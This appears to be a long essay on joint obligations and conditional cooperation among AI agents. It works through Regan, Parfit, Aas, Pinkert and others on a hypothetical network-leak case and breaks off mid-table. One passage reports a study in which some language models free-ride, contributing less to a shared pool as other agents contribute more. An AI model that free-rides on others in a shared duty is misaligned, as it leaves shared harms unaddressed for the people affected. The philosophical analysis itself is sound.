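# Conditional cooperation by AI agents that share an obligation

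## Joint obligations and the problem of waiting for others

A joint obligation is a duty that several agents hold together and that none of them can fulfill alone. Philosophers usually introduce the idea with rescue cases. Schwenkenbecher's *Collective Moral Obligations* (2019) describes a hiker pinned under a fallen tree in a remote area when two other hikers come by. Neither of them can have a duty to free the hiker alone, because the tree is too heavy for one person to lift. Yet most people think that something has gone badly wrong if both walk on. The same structure can arise among AI agents (software systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) when different owners run agents whose actions have combined effects. A natural proposal for such cases is conditional cooperation, in which each agent is ready to do its part if the others do theirs. For a machine, someone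 has to specify that readiness exactly, and someone else may need to check that the machine has it.

### What makes an obligation joint

States, companies and armies can hold duties as bodies because they have procedures for deciding and acting as one. The two hikers have no such procedure. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) considers groups like theirs, starting from the principles that only agents can hold duties and that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. For example, five strangers witness a car crash and can save the driver only by working together. The group cannot hold the duty to save the driver because it is not an organised agent, and no single stranger can hold it because none of them can save the driver alone. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the five hold the duty together, much as two people can perform a dance that neither could perform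 alone, without there being a third entity that does the dancing.

A joint obligation also differs from a set of separate duties. If five million people independently decide to burn less petrol, their savings add up, but each person could have done their share whatever the rest did. Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Moral Duties* (2014) objects to the view that the crash witnesses, too, have only separate duties, so that each must help but nobody has a duty to save the driver. On that view, if everyone walked away, we could blame each of them for not helping but nobody for failing to save a life. The view seems simpler because it needs only one kind of duty, but it makes it harder to explain why each person must help. The obvious explanation is that together they ought to save the driver.

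An AI agent with a separate duty has finished once it has done its own part, but one that shares a joint obligation has not finished if the other parts are missing. It may have to prompt the others or look for a second-best course. Whether present-day AI agents can hold moral duties is disputed, but the distinction applies even if they cannot, since the duty may belong to the firms and the agents may only have the job of carrying it out.

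### Two agents and a leak

In a hypothetical case, two firms share a network, and each has an AI agent that controls the routers in one half of it. Both agents discover at the same moment that customer records are leaking out. An agent contributes by isolating its own half, which cuts off all outside traffic there and takes down the services that depend on it. If only one agent does this, the leak moves to the other half, and the firms have an outage without stopping the leak. Each agent must choose before it can see what the other has done.

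Suppose first that both firms care only about the overall result. The numbers below come from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), where two people, Whiff and Poof, each choose whether to push a button.

| Value of the overall result | Agent B isolates | Agent B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A isolates | 10 | 0 |
| Agent A waits | 0 | 6 |

Both should isolate, but the instruction "do whatever has the best consequences, given what the other does" does not guarantee that they will. If B isolates, A does best to isolate, which yields 10 rather than 0, but if B waits, A does best to wait, which yields 6 rather than 0. So if both wait, each has followed the instruction, yet they get 6 when they could have had 10. Regan offers this as a defect in act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no available alternative would have better consequences. Good motives do not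 solve the problem, since both agents already want the same thing. Hayward makes the general point in *Doing Our “Best”?* that altruists who each do their individual best often do worse than altruists who reason as a team.

In *What We Together Do*, a draft reply to Regan, Parfit (1988) argues that two agents can each act rightly although they act wrongly together, and denies that this is a defect. When A asks what it should do, B's choice is part of the circumstances, but when the question is what the two should do together, B's choice is still open. In practice, Parfit thinks that each agent should predict what the other will do and respond to that.

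The prediction needs surprisingly little confidence. Let p be A's probability that B will isolate. Isolating then has an expected value of 10p, and waiting has an expected value of 6(1 − p). Isolating is better when

10p > 6 − 6p, that is, 16p > 6, or p > 0.375.

If the partner is equally likely to isolate or wait, isolating has an expected value of 5 and waiting has an expected value of 3, so an agent with no idea what its partner will do should still contribute. The same is true with numbers other than Regan's, as long as a lone contribution is equally bad whoever makes it and joint action beats joint inaction, because the threshold for contributing then stays below one half.

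Regan rejects even odds as a solution and has a good counterexample, which changes one cell so that the result is worth 5 when A alone isolates (perhaps because A's half carries most of the records). At even odds, A expects 7.5 from isolating and 3 from waiting, so A isolates. B expects 5 from isolating and 5.5 from waiting, so B waits. They end up with 5, half of what was available. The source of p also matters. With the original payoffs, if each agent has watched the other sit out earlier incidents and puts p at 0.3, both will wait again, and each forecast will look well founded.

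A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's case, objected that the agents could just talk to each other. The blogger replied that talking does not solve the formal problem, because if both agents agree to act and then perversely fail to, each has still done the best it could given the other's failure. That seems right about the theory, but for an engineer's purposes, a message that raises p above 0.375 is enough in this game.

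### When contributing has a private cost

Suppose instead that each agent considers only its own firm's accounts, and that one isolation slows the leak, which is worth 4 to each firm. A second isolation stops the leak, which is worth another 3 to each. Isolating costs a firm 5 in lost service. If neither agent acts, each firm ends up with 1. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| Payoffs to A and B | Agent B isolates | Agent B waits |
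| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A isolates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent A waits | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of the payoffs. A player does best by exploiting a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when both refuse, and worst by cooperating alone. Whatever B does, A gets more by waiting (5 rather than 3 if B acts, 1 rather than 0 if B waits). The same holds for B, so both wait and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

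Confidence in the other agent no longer helps. Isolating is worth 3p to A, while waiting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Waiting is therefore better by 1 + p, so A's incentive to wait grows as A becomes surer that B will contribute. Some language models behave in roughly this way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), AI agents contributed to a shared pool that had to reach a target, and most of them contributed less as Grok 4.20, a generous contributor, filled more of the seats. This was mostly harmless for two of the models, which stopped once the pool had reached its target, but GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less even while the pool was still short. Qwen3-235B did not show the decline, so the tendency is specific to particular models.

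Game theorists compare situations like these by their Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The first table has two equilibria, one in which both players isolate and one in which both wait. The second has only one, in which both wait.

That difference determines which safeguards are worth having. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) separates miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. For miscoordination, it suggests communication, conventions and better models of other agents. Its suggestions for conflict include incentives, ways of establishing trust, and governance of the agents. In the network case, a shared alarm code would probably fix the first game but wouldn't help with the second,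 where an agent that hears "I will isolate" has even more reason to wait.

A fine could resolve the dilemma. If every agent that waits pays a fine of more than 2, isolating becomes the better choice whatever the other does. But if the fine falls only on an agent that waits while the other isolates, both isolating becomes an equilibrium and both waiting remains one. The dilemma then becomes a coordination problem, and each agent must again guess what the other will do.

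Two agents' inaction does not reveal which game they are in, because both waiting is an equilibrium in each table. A log in which neither agent isolated its half is equally consistent with both agents lacking information and with both lacking a motive.

### A rule that two outcomes satisfy

A designer might hope to solve both problems with a mutual condition, under which each agent contributes if and only if the other does. No agent would then contribute alone or free-ride. The designer can check this condition against the four possible outcomes.

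| Agent A | Agent B | Does A keep the rule? | Does B keep the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributes | Contributes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributes | Waits | No | No |
| Waits | Contributes | No | No |
| Waits | Waits | Yes | Yes |

The rule "contribute if and only if the other does" has some value because it excludes outcomes where only one agent contributes. But it still allows both to contribute or both to wait. A's rule and B's rule are both equivalent to "A and B do the same", so giving the rule to the second agent adds no constraint. Dropping "only if" does not help, because "contribute if the other does" also allows both to wait.

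The result of running this rule in software depends on details the rule leaves out. Suppose each agent repeatedly checks the other's current state and copies it. If both halves start open, they stay open and the records keep leaking. If A's half is closed and B's is open, the result depends on who checks first. If A does, it reopens its half and both wait. If B does, it closes its half and the leak stops. If they check at the same time, they swap states and keep swapping.

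People can get stuck in the same place. On Schwenkenbecher's 2013 account, a member of the group must contribute until there is reason to believe that the goal has been reached or that others whose help is necessary will not give it. In deadlock, everyone says "I will if you do" and nobody goes first. In mutual release, nobody is willing, and each refusal gives the others their reason not to act. Schwenkenbecher thinks it cannot be right that everyone escapes the obligation in this way, and Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, argues that the unwillingness of all cannot excuse each. Both cases fall in the last row of the table, although only the agents in deadlock are willing to act.

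### Acts, predictions and dispositions

Suppose that at 14:04 agent B assigns a probability of 0.9 to agent A isolating its half at 14:05, and A then does so. B's estimate is a prediction, and A's isolating its half is an act. A disposition is a standing fact about what A would do if some condition held, whether or not it ever does. Here, a conditional disposition is a standing tendency to contribute when a stated condition about the other agents holds, and that condition is called the trigger.

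B can accurately predict what A will do even if A has no tendency to respond to B. For example, A's half may have been due for maintenance at 14:05 and would have gone down anyway. B's forecast would then have been excellent, and B would have done well to rely on it. Regan draws a related distinction between an agent that does what a theory requires and one that would do so whatever the others did. When both agents wait in the first game, A has done what act-utilitarianism requires, but A may be disposed to wait even if B isolates.

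So one run of the network case is weak evidence of what kind of agent A is. A conditional contributor looks like an agent that never contributes if its partner waits, and like one that always contributes if its partner contributes. An observer has to see A with both kinds of partner to tell the three apart, and even then has seen only some of the conditions that A might meet. Failures can also mislead an observer. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) gives the example of a soldier who is prepared to fire on command but whose gun jams. In one sense of "prepared", the soldier was not prepared, since no shot followed the order. In another sense, which Aas thinks we can hold people to, someone is prepared if they will act when the condition holds and they are able to. The soldier was prepared in this second sense. An agent whose router ignores the shutdown command is in the same position.

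An exact specification of an agent's disposition names the trigger, the evidence the agent needs that the trigger has occurred, the agent's own part, and what the agent does in the meantime. An example is "If a signed message from B, received before 14:04, commits B to isolating at 14:05, isolate at 14:05; until then keep traffic flowing and send B a status report every ten seconds." This is far better than "cooperate if B cooperates", but it can still deadlock if B has the same instruction and neither agent is allowed to send the first commitment.

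Verification is separate from specification, since an agent can ignore even a perfect specification. It means establishing that the agent has the specified disposition, including in situations that have not occurred. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) describes an audit for teams of language-model agents in which the application declares, before the run, which actions and results will count. The auditor then checks each relevant update, assignment and final decision against that declaration, which requires more than a log of messages. This improves on reading transcripts, but it covers only what the team did in that run, and it assumes that the agents are fully cooperative and have no strategy of their own. Testing a conditional disposition also requires other agents, because the condition concerns them. Hammond and colleagues complained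 in 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation.

This leaves open what, if anything, an agent's contribution should depend on. An agent could wait for the others to act, which is safe but may mean that nobody starts. It could respond to their willingness, as in Regan's own theory, under which each agent should identify those willing to cooperate and do its part in the group's best plan. If it can read their programs or has their signatures, it could rely on those. Or it could contribute regardless and accept that it will sometimes do so alone.

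## The view that each agent must be ready to contribute if others will

Nobody escapes a duty just by being unwilling to do it. The case is less clear when someone else is unwilling and the task needs both people. Goodin denies that two unwilling hikers can excuse each other, but he accepts the other person's refusal as an excuse for someone who would have done their part if the other had. Some philosophers have gone on to argue that this kind of readiness is what a joint obligation requires of each member.

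### What "I will if you will" leaves out

Two agents that are each ready to act if the other does can wait for each other forever. Goodin's stronger form, which Aas reports, is "I will if you will and I will (if you will if I will)". Under the added clause, an agent acts if the other is ready to act in return, even if the other hasn't acted yet. Suppose A and B, the two agents in the network case, both follow this form and know this about each other. By its first clause, B will isolate its half if A does. This meets the condition in A's second clause, so A isolates its half, and the same reasoning applies to B. If B always waited, whatever A did, the condition would be false and A would keep its half open.

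This works only if "B will if A will" describes a disposition of B's, something that is true or false of B whether or not A acts. In elementary logic, by contrast, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If "if" is read that way, "B will if A will" is automatically true whenever A does nothing, and A's second clause then requires A to act. A can therefore satisfy the clause only by acting, which makes it a plain "I will" rather than a conditional commitment. To know whether B has the disposition, A needs evidence about what B would do, which is harder to get than evidence about what B is doing.

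Philosophers who study joint action have faced the same circularity. David Velleman proposed that two people jointly intend to go for a walk when each intends to go so long as the other intends likewise. Abraham Roth objected that if each intention exists only if the other does, then each depends on itself and nothing has settled whether the two are going. Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, replies that the condition belongs inside the intention. "I intend to go if you intend to" describes an intention I already have, which becomes active when I learn that you have its counterpart, whereas "If you intend to go, I intend to go" describes one that may not exist yet. Similarly, two software agents that already run the rule can detect it in each other, but if two firms each plan to install it only after the other has, neither will install it.

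### Readiness as a matter of belief

A simpler theory would do without dispositions. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, imagines a furniture company whose four members drop a piano on a child. The child will die unless all four men lift the piano soon. The company has a duty to lift it, but if three of the men ran away, it would be pointless for the fourth, Kewa, to keep heaving at his corner when he could be looking for help. Lawford-Smith concludes that each man must do his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others will not.

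Because of the word "reasonably", Kewa cannot excuse himself by saying that he doubts the other three when they have bent down and are waiting for him to take his corner. His share also includes trying to persuade the others. The duty covers the whole conditional, so Kewa must either lift or reasonably believe that the others won't. If he reasonably believes they won't and goes for help, he has fulfilled his duty as a member, even though the piano is still on the child.

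The exception changes with the way that contributions combine. Lawford-Smith distinguishes four cases.

| How contributions combine | A member must contribute unless the member reasonably believes that ... |
| --- | --- |
| Every contribution makes things better | (no exception) |
| The task needs everyone | at least one other member will not contribute |
| Some smaller number is enough | enough others will contribute |
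| Some smaller number is enough, and extra help does harm | so many others will contribute that one more would get in the way |

When a task needs every member, a member is excused if it doubts that the others will contribute, but when fewer are enough, it is excused if it is confident that enough others will. An agent that applied the wrong exception would drop out exactly when the group needed it. The two-agent network leak needs both agents, so the first exception applies.

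This theory has an odd result, which Lawford-Smith accepts. If each of the four men has good evidence that the others will run, all four can leave having done their individual duties, while the company has failed in its own. The result looks worse if the men agree in advance not to lift, because the agreement gives each man excellent evidence that the others won't. Lawford-Smith, who credits the case to Goodin, answers that the men are to blame for making the agreement but not for their later failure to lift. That answer is reasonable, but it requires an earlier act for which to blame them. Four men who don't care about the child, and who know this about one another, have the same evidence without having made any agreement, and the exception as written excuses them from persuading as well as from lifting.

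### Caligula's bodyguard

Aas uses two versions of one case to argue that the belief-based theory requires too much of people's beliefs and too little of their motives. Only the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards can remove him, and only by killing him together. Spies prevent them from planning. A guard who starts an attempt that the others don't join will suffer horribly.

In the first version, each guard knows that the others are probably as revolted as he is, but cannot be confident that they would join in. Suppose he values success at 1 and a failed attempt at −9. If p is the chance that the others follow, starting is worthwhile only if p > 9(1 − p), that is, if p is above 0.9. A guard who puts p at 0.6 is not confident enough to start, but he also cannot reasonably believe that the others will refuse. So he can satisfy the belief-based duty only by starting a reckless attack. Aas thinks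 that no guard has a duty to do that, although the bodyguard as a group still ought to remove Caligula.

Lawford-Smith could reply that the guards as a group have no duty to act, because they are not able to. She argues that the German army was not able to overthrow Hitler, because any soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant and died for it. A bodyguard full of spies seems to be in much the same position. Aas reaches a different answer by asking what would happen if all the guards tried together, and stipulating that they would succeed. So the first version will persuade only those who already accept that test of what a group can do.

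The second version is better evidence. Each guard again reasonably thinks that his fellows are decent and would join in if the chance were good enough, but this time many of them would falter. Two guards could have the same evidence, both be uncertain, and both stand at their posts, though only the first would join if he became confident that the others would. Aas holds that the first has done everything he owes and the second has not. Their acts and beliefs are the same, so the difference must lie in their dispositions. We can see that the second guard is at fault without settling what the group was able to do.

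### Aas's two formulas

Aas states the resulting duty in two ways. The longer version, which he calls the Complex Obligation, applies to every member of a group that has an obligation:

O ( PART or ( UNCERTAIN and PREP (~UNCERTAIN, PART) ) )

Here O means "it is obligatory that", PART means that the member does their part, and UNCERTAIN means that the member is sufficiently and reasonably uncertain that the others will act. The sign ~ means "not". PREP takes a condition and then an action, so the last term means "prepared to do one's part on ceasing to be uncertain". In words, each member must either contribute, or be uncertain about the others and prepared to contribute if the uncertainty goes away. The Simple Obligation keeps only the final term:

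O ( PREP (~UNCERTAIN, PART) )

Aas argues that the Complex Obligation nearly reduces to a duty to be prepared, although a duty to do one thing or else two others does not generally reduce to a duty to do one of those two. If a member is prepared in the required way but violates the Complex Obligation, the member has not contributed. The member also cannot be uncertain, since being both uncertain and prepared would satisfy the obligation. So the condition for acting has been met, and the member was prepared to act on it but did not. The only remaining explanation is that the member was unable to act, like the soldier whose gun jams, and Aas does not think anyone can have a duty to be ready for something they will be unable to do.

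The argument does not work in the other direction, because someone can contribute without being prepared to. Aas imagines a tow-truck driver on strike who refuses to help with a job but hands the keys to a substitute to avoid being fired. If handing over the keys counts as the driver's part, he has satisfied the Complex Obligation but not the Simple one. Aas sets such cases aside because they could only add to the groups that can have obligations, and his aim is to show that many groups can. That is fair for his purpose, but the gap matters more to someone choosing software, because an agent that contributed for an unrelated reason may not contribute next time.

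### Signalling and organising

Members' readiness to contribute doesn't help if nobody can detect it. Aas argues that the duty to be ready already includes a duty to organise. If I must be willing to pay for a meal, and I know that the restaurant takes only cash, I must be willing to pay cash. Likewise, if a group can act together only by changing how it communicates, then members who must be ready to act must be ready to help change it. In the case of the German army, each officer would become willing to act if others are, work to remove the barriers to showing that willingness, signal it, and then do his part. If the officers could have done all this, and one could reasonably have asked it of them, then the army could and should have acted.

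Aas makes the duty to help with organising conditional too, in that members must be ready to do their part if the others will do theirs. So officers who are each ready to signal if the others signal may all stay silent. Lawford-Smith noticed the same regress in 2012: people also have to act together to form a group, and the regress stops only when somebody believes that the others will do their shares. In practice, agents can get started if the first step takes so little effort and risk that one of them can take it without any assurance. A network agent can send a status message with almost no effort or risk, whereas a guard who whispers to the wrong colleague may die.

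Aas also offers a test for whether an unorganised group has an obligation. It does if its members ought to be ready to do their parts and their readiness would make joint action sufficiently likely. One of his examples is a crowd of beachgoers who can save a swimmer only by forming a human chain. If they are all ready but share no language, and so cannot coordinate, Aas would not blame anyone for the drowning. AI agents that are ready to help but share no message format would be in the same position.

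Lawford-Smith argues in *What 'We'?* (2015) that such a crowd cannot have an obligation, because it is not an agent. If it takes three friends to push a car and two refuse, the third has at most a conditional duty to push if the others push or signal that they are willing. Aas would ask nearly the same of the third friend. The two philosophers differ more over who has failed if nobody acts, and Lawford-Smith would rather have people become more responsive to one another or set up organised groups in advance. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson accept that several agents can have an obligation together, but think this can be so without any of them having an individual obligation to contribute. If they are right, a designer cannot work out an agent's instructions from the group's obligation alone.

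### Two factories

In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, Pinkert (2015) derives a similar duty from act consequentialism, the family of theories that includes act-utilitarianism. In the paper's example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each factory employs 100 workers, and 100 people downstream make their living by fishing. Waste from either factory alone is enough to kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to clean production, that factory cannot compete and its workers lose their livelihoods. The table shows how many livelihoods survive in each case.

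| Livelihoods preserved | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

This case has the same structure as Regan's game, but Pinkert adds that each owner would pollute even if the other produced cleanly, and that both know it. Since Ben would pollute either way, Ann can only make things worse by switching to clean production, and the same goes for Ben. So neither acts wrongly according to act consequentialism, although together they have needlessly deprived 100 people of their livelihoods. Both would be acting wrongly under a rule that each owner must do what would be best if everyone did it. But that rule would also require Ann to ruin her own workers without helping the fishers, which Pinkert calls reckless.

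Pinkert instead keeps act consequentialism and adds a requirement about character. An agent must do what is best in the actual circumstances, and must also be disposed to do what would be best whatever combination of actions the others chose. He calls this modal robustness, meaning that the agent would also act rightly in situations that did not occur. Ann fails the test because she would pollute even if Ben produced cleanly. Pinkert's independent reason for the requirement is that someone who reliably acts well because they care about what matters is better than someone who merely happens to act well. The requirement also assigns blame correctly, since only Ben is at fault if he pollutes when Ann would have followed his lead in producing cleanly.

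The two halves of the requirement serve the same purposes as Goodin's two clauses. The half about character makes Ben someone who will produce cleanly if Ann does. The half about action then requires Ann to switch to clean production, because Ben would follow and 300 livelihoods would be preserved instead of 200. Two agents that meet the whole requirement cannot keep waiting for each other indefinitely, as two agents with only the "if and only if" rule can.

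Pinkert proves this for any number of agents by induction, which means proving it for two and then showing that it still holds each time another agent is added. If two agents reach less than the best result open to them, at least one of them, say A, had another action that belongs to a best combination. If A's actual choice was not the best available to it, A acted wrongly. If it was, switching would not have produced the best result, so B would have failed to complete the combination and therefore lacks the required disposition.

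The argument extends to three agents, A, B and C, who fall short of the best result they could achieve together. As before, A had an action that belongs to a best combination, and A is at fault unless its actual choice was the best available to it. If it was, B and C would have failed to complete the combination after A switched. With A's switch held fixed, B and C are two agents who fall short of the best result open to them, so by the argument for two agents, one of them is at fault. This fault concerns what that agent would do if A switched, which the requirement covers. The same reasoning leads from three agents to four, and so on.

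### When nobody can see the others' choice

The proof assumes that the agents know all the relevant facts and would still know them if others acted differently. That assumption fails when agents choose at the same moment. Suppose Ann correctly infers from Ben's past conduct that he will pollute. If he surprised her and produced cleanly, she would find out too late to change her own choice. She would act the same way in both cases, so she cannot be someone who pollutes if Ben pollutes but produces cleanly if Ben produces cleanly. The requirement is then impossible to meet. Pinkert replies that a good person in this position does what is best in the actual world, as far as she can tell, and Ann therefore pollutes. If Ben reasons the same way, both pollute and neither is at fault.

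This is a serious limit for AI agents because in the network case an agent cannot observe the others' acts in time, so being ready to respond to them does not help.

Pinkert's most practical remedy is an earlier stage in which the agents can talk. They take turns in a conversation, so each can respond to what the other proposes. The best Ann and Ben can do at that stage is agree to produce cleanly, which gives each the confidence to do it. Pinkert argues that Regan's procedure for finding willing partners also needs such a stage. The blogger who discussed Regan's case worried that agents might agree and then perversely fail to act, but two agents who meet Pinkert's requirement at both stages would keep the agreement.

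If the agents can't talk, Pinkert suggests looking at what they expect of each other. Let q be the probability Ann assigns to Ben producing cleanly. On average, producing cleanly preserves 300q + 100(1 − q) livelihoods and polluting preserves 100q + 200(1 − q), so producing cleanly is better when q is above 1/3. If both pollute, then at least one of them either ignored the odds or thought cooperation fairly unlikely, and one can ask why. Ben may be known for not caring, which is his fault, or Ann may never have bothered to find out, which is hers, or she may have made an innocent mistake, which excuses her. Pinkert offers this as a plan for further work, not as a proof.

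He also proposes, without arguing for it, a duty to make one's willingness to cooperate known. His example is an arms dealer whose refusal to sell to a warlord would make no difference, because other dealers would step in. The dealer could sign a pledge that takes effect if enough others sign, or could stop selling to show willingness. He concedes that this may conflict with doing what is best, since the dealer's employees may lose their jobs over a signal that the other dealers ignore.

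### Can action and character conflict?

Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, object that Pinkert's two demands can conflict. In their main case, a man is about to kill 20 children but will release 19 of them if a passing botanist kills the other. Killing the child has the best consequences, but the botanist can do it only by becoming numb to the humanity of innocent people, and will then act badly in many other situations. If the botanist refuses, his character is protected but 19 more children die. In a less dramatic case, Ann cannot use the same time both to improve her factory and to prepare herself for hardships she may never meet. Forcehimes and Semrau think that a moral theory must not make a set of demands that nobody can fully satisfy.

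The objection goes beyond Pinkert's requirement as worded, which covers what an agent would do if other agents acted differently in the situation at hand, not the botanist's conduct in later situations. But his appeal to virtue invites the wider reading, and in the simultaneous case Ann cannot satisfy both demands as first stated. Pinkert deals with that conflict by putting the actual world first. Whether the objection applies to AI agents depends on how they work. An agent that follows a fixed list of responses can carry out one without changing the rest, but an agent that keeps learning from what it does is more like the botanist.

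Forcehimes and Semrau also object that Pinkert never explains how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. If Ann made herself stubborn by a wrongful act, act consequentialism can already condemn that act. If she had a good enough reason, nobody needs to condemn her. The remaining possibility is that each one's stubbornness is harmless only because the other is stubborn, which Forcehimes and Semrau reject as circular. But two choices can support each other in this way without either having come first, as when both agents wait in Regan's game. Two firms could each ship an agent that never isolates, each correctly expecting the other to do the same, and neither could improve the outcome by changing its own agent. Still, it is worth asking how a software agent got its disposition, because somebody usually chose or approved it.

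### Making each contribution matter

A related proposal addresses the problem that a single contribution seems pointless. Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, discusses Parfit's example of 10,000 people who each have a pint of water that they could add to a cart for 10,000 thirsty people in the desert. One pint more or less makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Fanciullo argues that each person should form the intention to contribute if and only if enough particular others form the same intention. The others must be particular people because an intention that depends on "enough others, whoever they are" would remain if any one of them withdrew. If each person's intention refers to the particular others, and everyone has true beliefs about these intentions, then one person's withdrawal makes all the rest withdraw, so each contribution makes a difference. Fanciullo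 adds that people who cannot see each other's intentions may also have to communicate them.

Requiring every named agent to take part gives each one a reason to contribute, but it makes the scheme fragile. Suppose that 100 agents name one another and that each independently has a 99 percent chance of forming the intention. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If any 90 contributions are enough, a rule that accepts any 90 would almost never fail. A designer who cares about the result should prefer that rule, even though most single contributions would then make no difference.

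### A readiness rule for the network agents

Put into instructions for agent A, the Simple Obligation, together with what Aas says about ability and signalling, comes to roughly this:

> Isolate your half of the network if you become certain enough that the other members will do their parts. Until then, stay ready to isolate it, and help with any signalling or organising that joint action needs. If you become certain enough but cannot isolate it, you have not broken this rule.

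Agent B gets the same instructions for its own half. The rule leaves several things open.

The rule does not identify the other members of the group. Aas thinks membership depends on whose willingness might affect whether the group succeeds. Suppose a third firm's agent controls a backup line that the leak could also use. If A and B leave that agent out, they can both follow the rule perfectly and end up with an outage while the records keep leaking.

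The rule also assumes that each agent's part is already settled. With two halves and two agents, the division is obvious. With twenty agents, of which any twelve could stop the leak, someone has to decide which twelve act. Otherwise, Lawford-Smith's exception for agents who doubt that others will act becomes an exception for agents who are confident that enough others will. Aas is not sure how to treat spare contributors. Their help may make one member's part easier, and he leaves open whether that should affect what the member owes or would just give people another way to excuse each other.

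"Sufficiently certain" requires a numerical threshold, and no single threshold fits every case. The threshold was 0.375 in Regan's version of the network game, 1/3 for the factories and 0.9 for the guard. Aas says only that it depends on the context, especially on what will happen to someone who acts alone.

Finally, the rule does not specify what A should do with its half while it waits. An agent that isolates its half when it thinks B is only as likely as not to do the same complies, since it would also isolate if it were sure of B. An agent that waits until it is 99 percent certain may comply too, if that counts as sufficient. The rule also does not determine who sends the first message, so both agents can comply while each waits for the other and the records leak.

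## The view that each agent must find the willing and follow the best plan

The readiness rule does not specify who belongs to the group or what an agent should do when a willing partner makes a mistake. Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, answers both questions. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves.

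### What the theory has to achieve

Regan wants a theory that is "adaptable", meaning that the agents who satisfy it, whichever and however many they are, produce the best results they can as a group, given what the rest do. Act-utilitarianism fails in the first network game because both agents can satisfy it by waiting. The rule "do what would be best if everyone did it" also fails, because a lone follower isolates to no benefit. Under co-operative utilitarianism, A and B both isolate if both are co-operators. If only A is one, A is a group of one and does whatever is best given B's conduct.

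Co-operating takes more than performing the right act. Two selfish agents might both isolate because each has misread its own firm's accounts, and they would get the 10 by accident. Regan holds that co-operators share a goal, understand the situation and know this about each other. In principle, each could also have beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on indefinitely, but Regan requires only a few true beliefs at the lower levels and no false ones at the higher levels.

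The economist Roy Harrod had already suggested that before joining a useful practice that many people ignore, one should ask whether it would do enough good if only conscientious people followed it. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as either circular or self-contradictory. The idea seems circular because a co-operator must identify the other co-operators correctly. Whether B is a co-operator therefore depends on whether B is right about A, which seems to depend on whether A is right about B. In chapter 9 of his book, Regan writes the idea out as a series of procedures, in enough detail to check whether it really is circular.

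### Checks that never end

His starting point is roughly this:

1. Be willing to do whatever step 5 requires.
2. Identify the other agents who are trying to follow this procedure and are willing to do what step 5 requires. These are the candidates.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving.
4. Work out the best plan for yourself and the candidates, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in the plan.

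If A and B both follow these steps correctly, both isolate. If B wants no part in the procedure, A leaves B out at step 2 and responds to whatever B does. But suppose B is willing and mistakenly concludes at step 4 that the best plan is for A to isolate while B waits. A follows every step correctly and isolates, B waits, and the result is worth 0. If A had also waited, the result would have been worth 6. A can follow the procedure without noticing B's error because no step requires A to check B's reasoning.

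Regan adds a check after step 4. Each agent now looks for candidates who have made an error at steps 2 to 4, drops them, and goes back to step 3. A would catch B's miscalculation, but B can also make a mistake at the new check. Suppose B wrongly decides that A has miscalculated, drops A, and waits. Meanwhile A has examined B's earlier steps, found nothing wrong, and isolated its half. The result is again worth 0.

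Another check, on how the candidates carried out the last one, would catch that mistake, but agents could make mistakes in that check too. Each new check would need a further one, and no agent can carry out infinitely many. Replacing them with a single step, which Regan labels 4*, at which each agent looks for errors at steps 2 to 4 and at 4* itself, would be circular. Whether A should drop B at 4* depends on whether B makes an error there, which depends on whether B should drop A, which depends on whether A makes an error there.

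### Procedure P

The version that works, procedure P, starts by treating everyone as a possible partner and then removes those who fail. In simplified form:

0. Count every other agent as a candidate.
1. Drop any candidate whose way of deciding has a formal fault, such as skipping a check, ignoring its own conclusion at a check, or finishing the procedure and then not acting on its own latest plan.
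2. Treat yourself and the remaining candidates as the group.
3. Find out how everyone outside the group behaves.
4. Work out the best plan for the group, given that behaviour.
5. Find out whether any candidate has made an error at an earlier step, or skipped one. If so, drop those candidates and return to step 2.
6. Find out whether any candidate is going back to step 2 again. If so, drop the candidates who are not going back, and return to step 2 yourself.
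7. Do your part in the current plan.

Step 6 stops the regress. Under the earlier procedures, A could leave and act while B was still going round and making new mistakes. P keeps A from leaving while any candidate is still going round, so A can still catch a late error.

P also avoids the circle in 4*. At step 5, A reviews only earlier steps. Steps 1 and 6 concern what B will do later, but A doesn't have to judge whether B will be right. At step 1, A needs to know only that B will act on its own conclusions, whatever they are. At step 6, A needs to know only whether B will repeat the procedure.

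### Two runs on the network

In the first run, both agents follow P correctly. A counts B as a candidate and finds no formal fault, so the group is A and B, with nobody outside it. The best plan is for both to isolate, which is worth 10. A finds that B has made no errors and is not repeating the procedure, so A isolates. B goes through the same steps and also isolates, which stops the leak.

In the second run, B makes the mistake that caused the single check to fail. At step 5, B wrongly concludes that A has miscalculated, drops A, and goes back to step 2, intending to wait. The table shows A's steps.

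| A's position | What A finds | What A does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pass, steps 0 to 4 | B has no formal fault, and the best plan is for both to isolate | Goes on |
| First pass, step 5 | B made no error at an earlier step | Goes on |
| First pass, step 6 | B is going back to step 2 | Goes back too |
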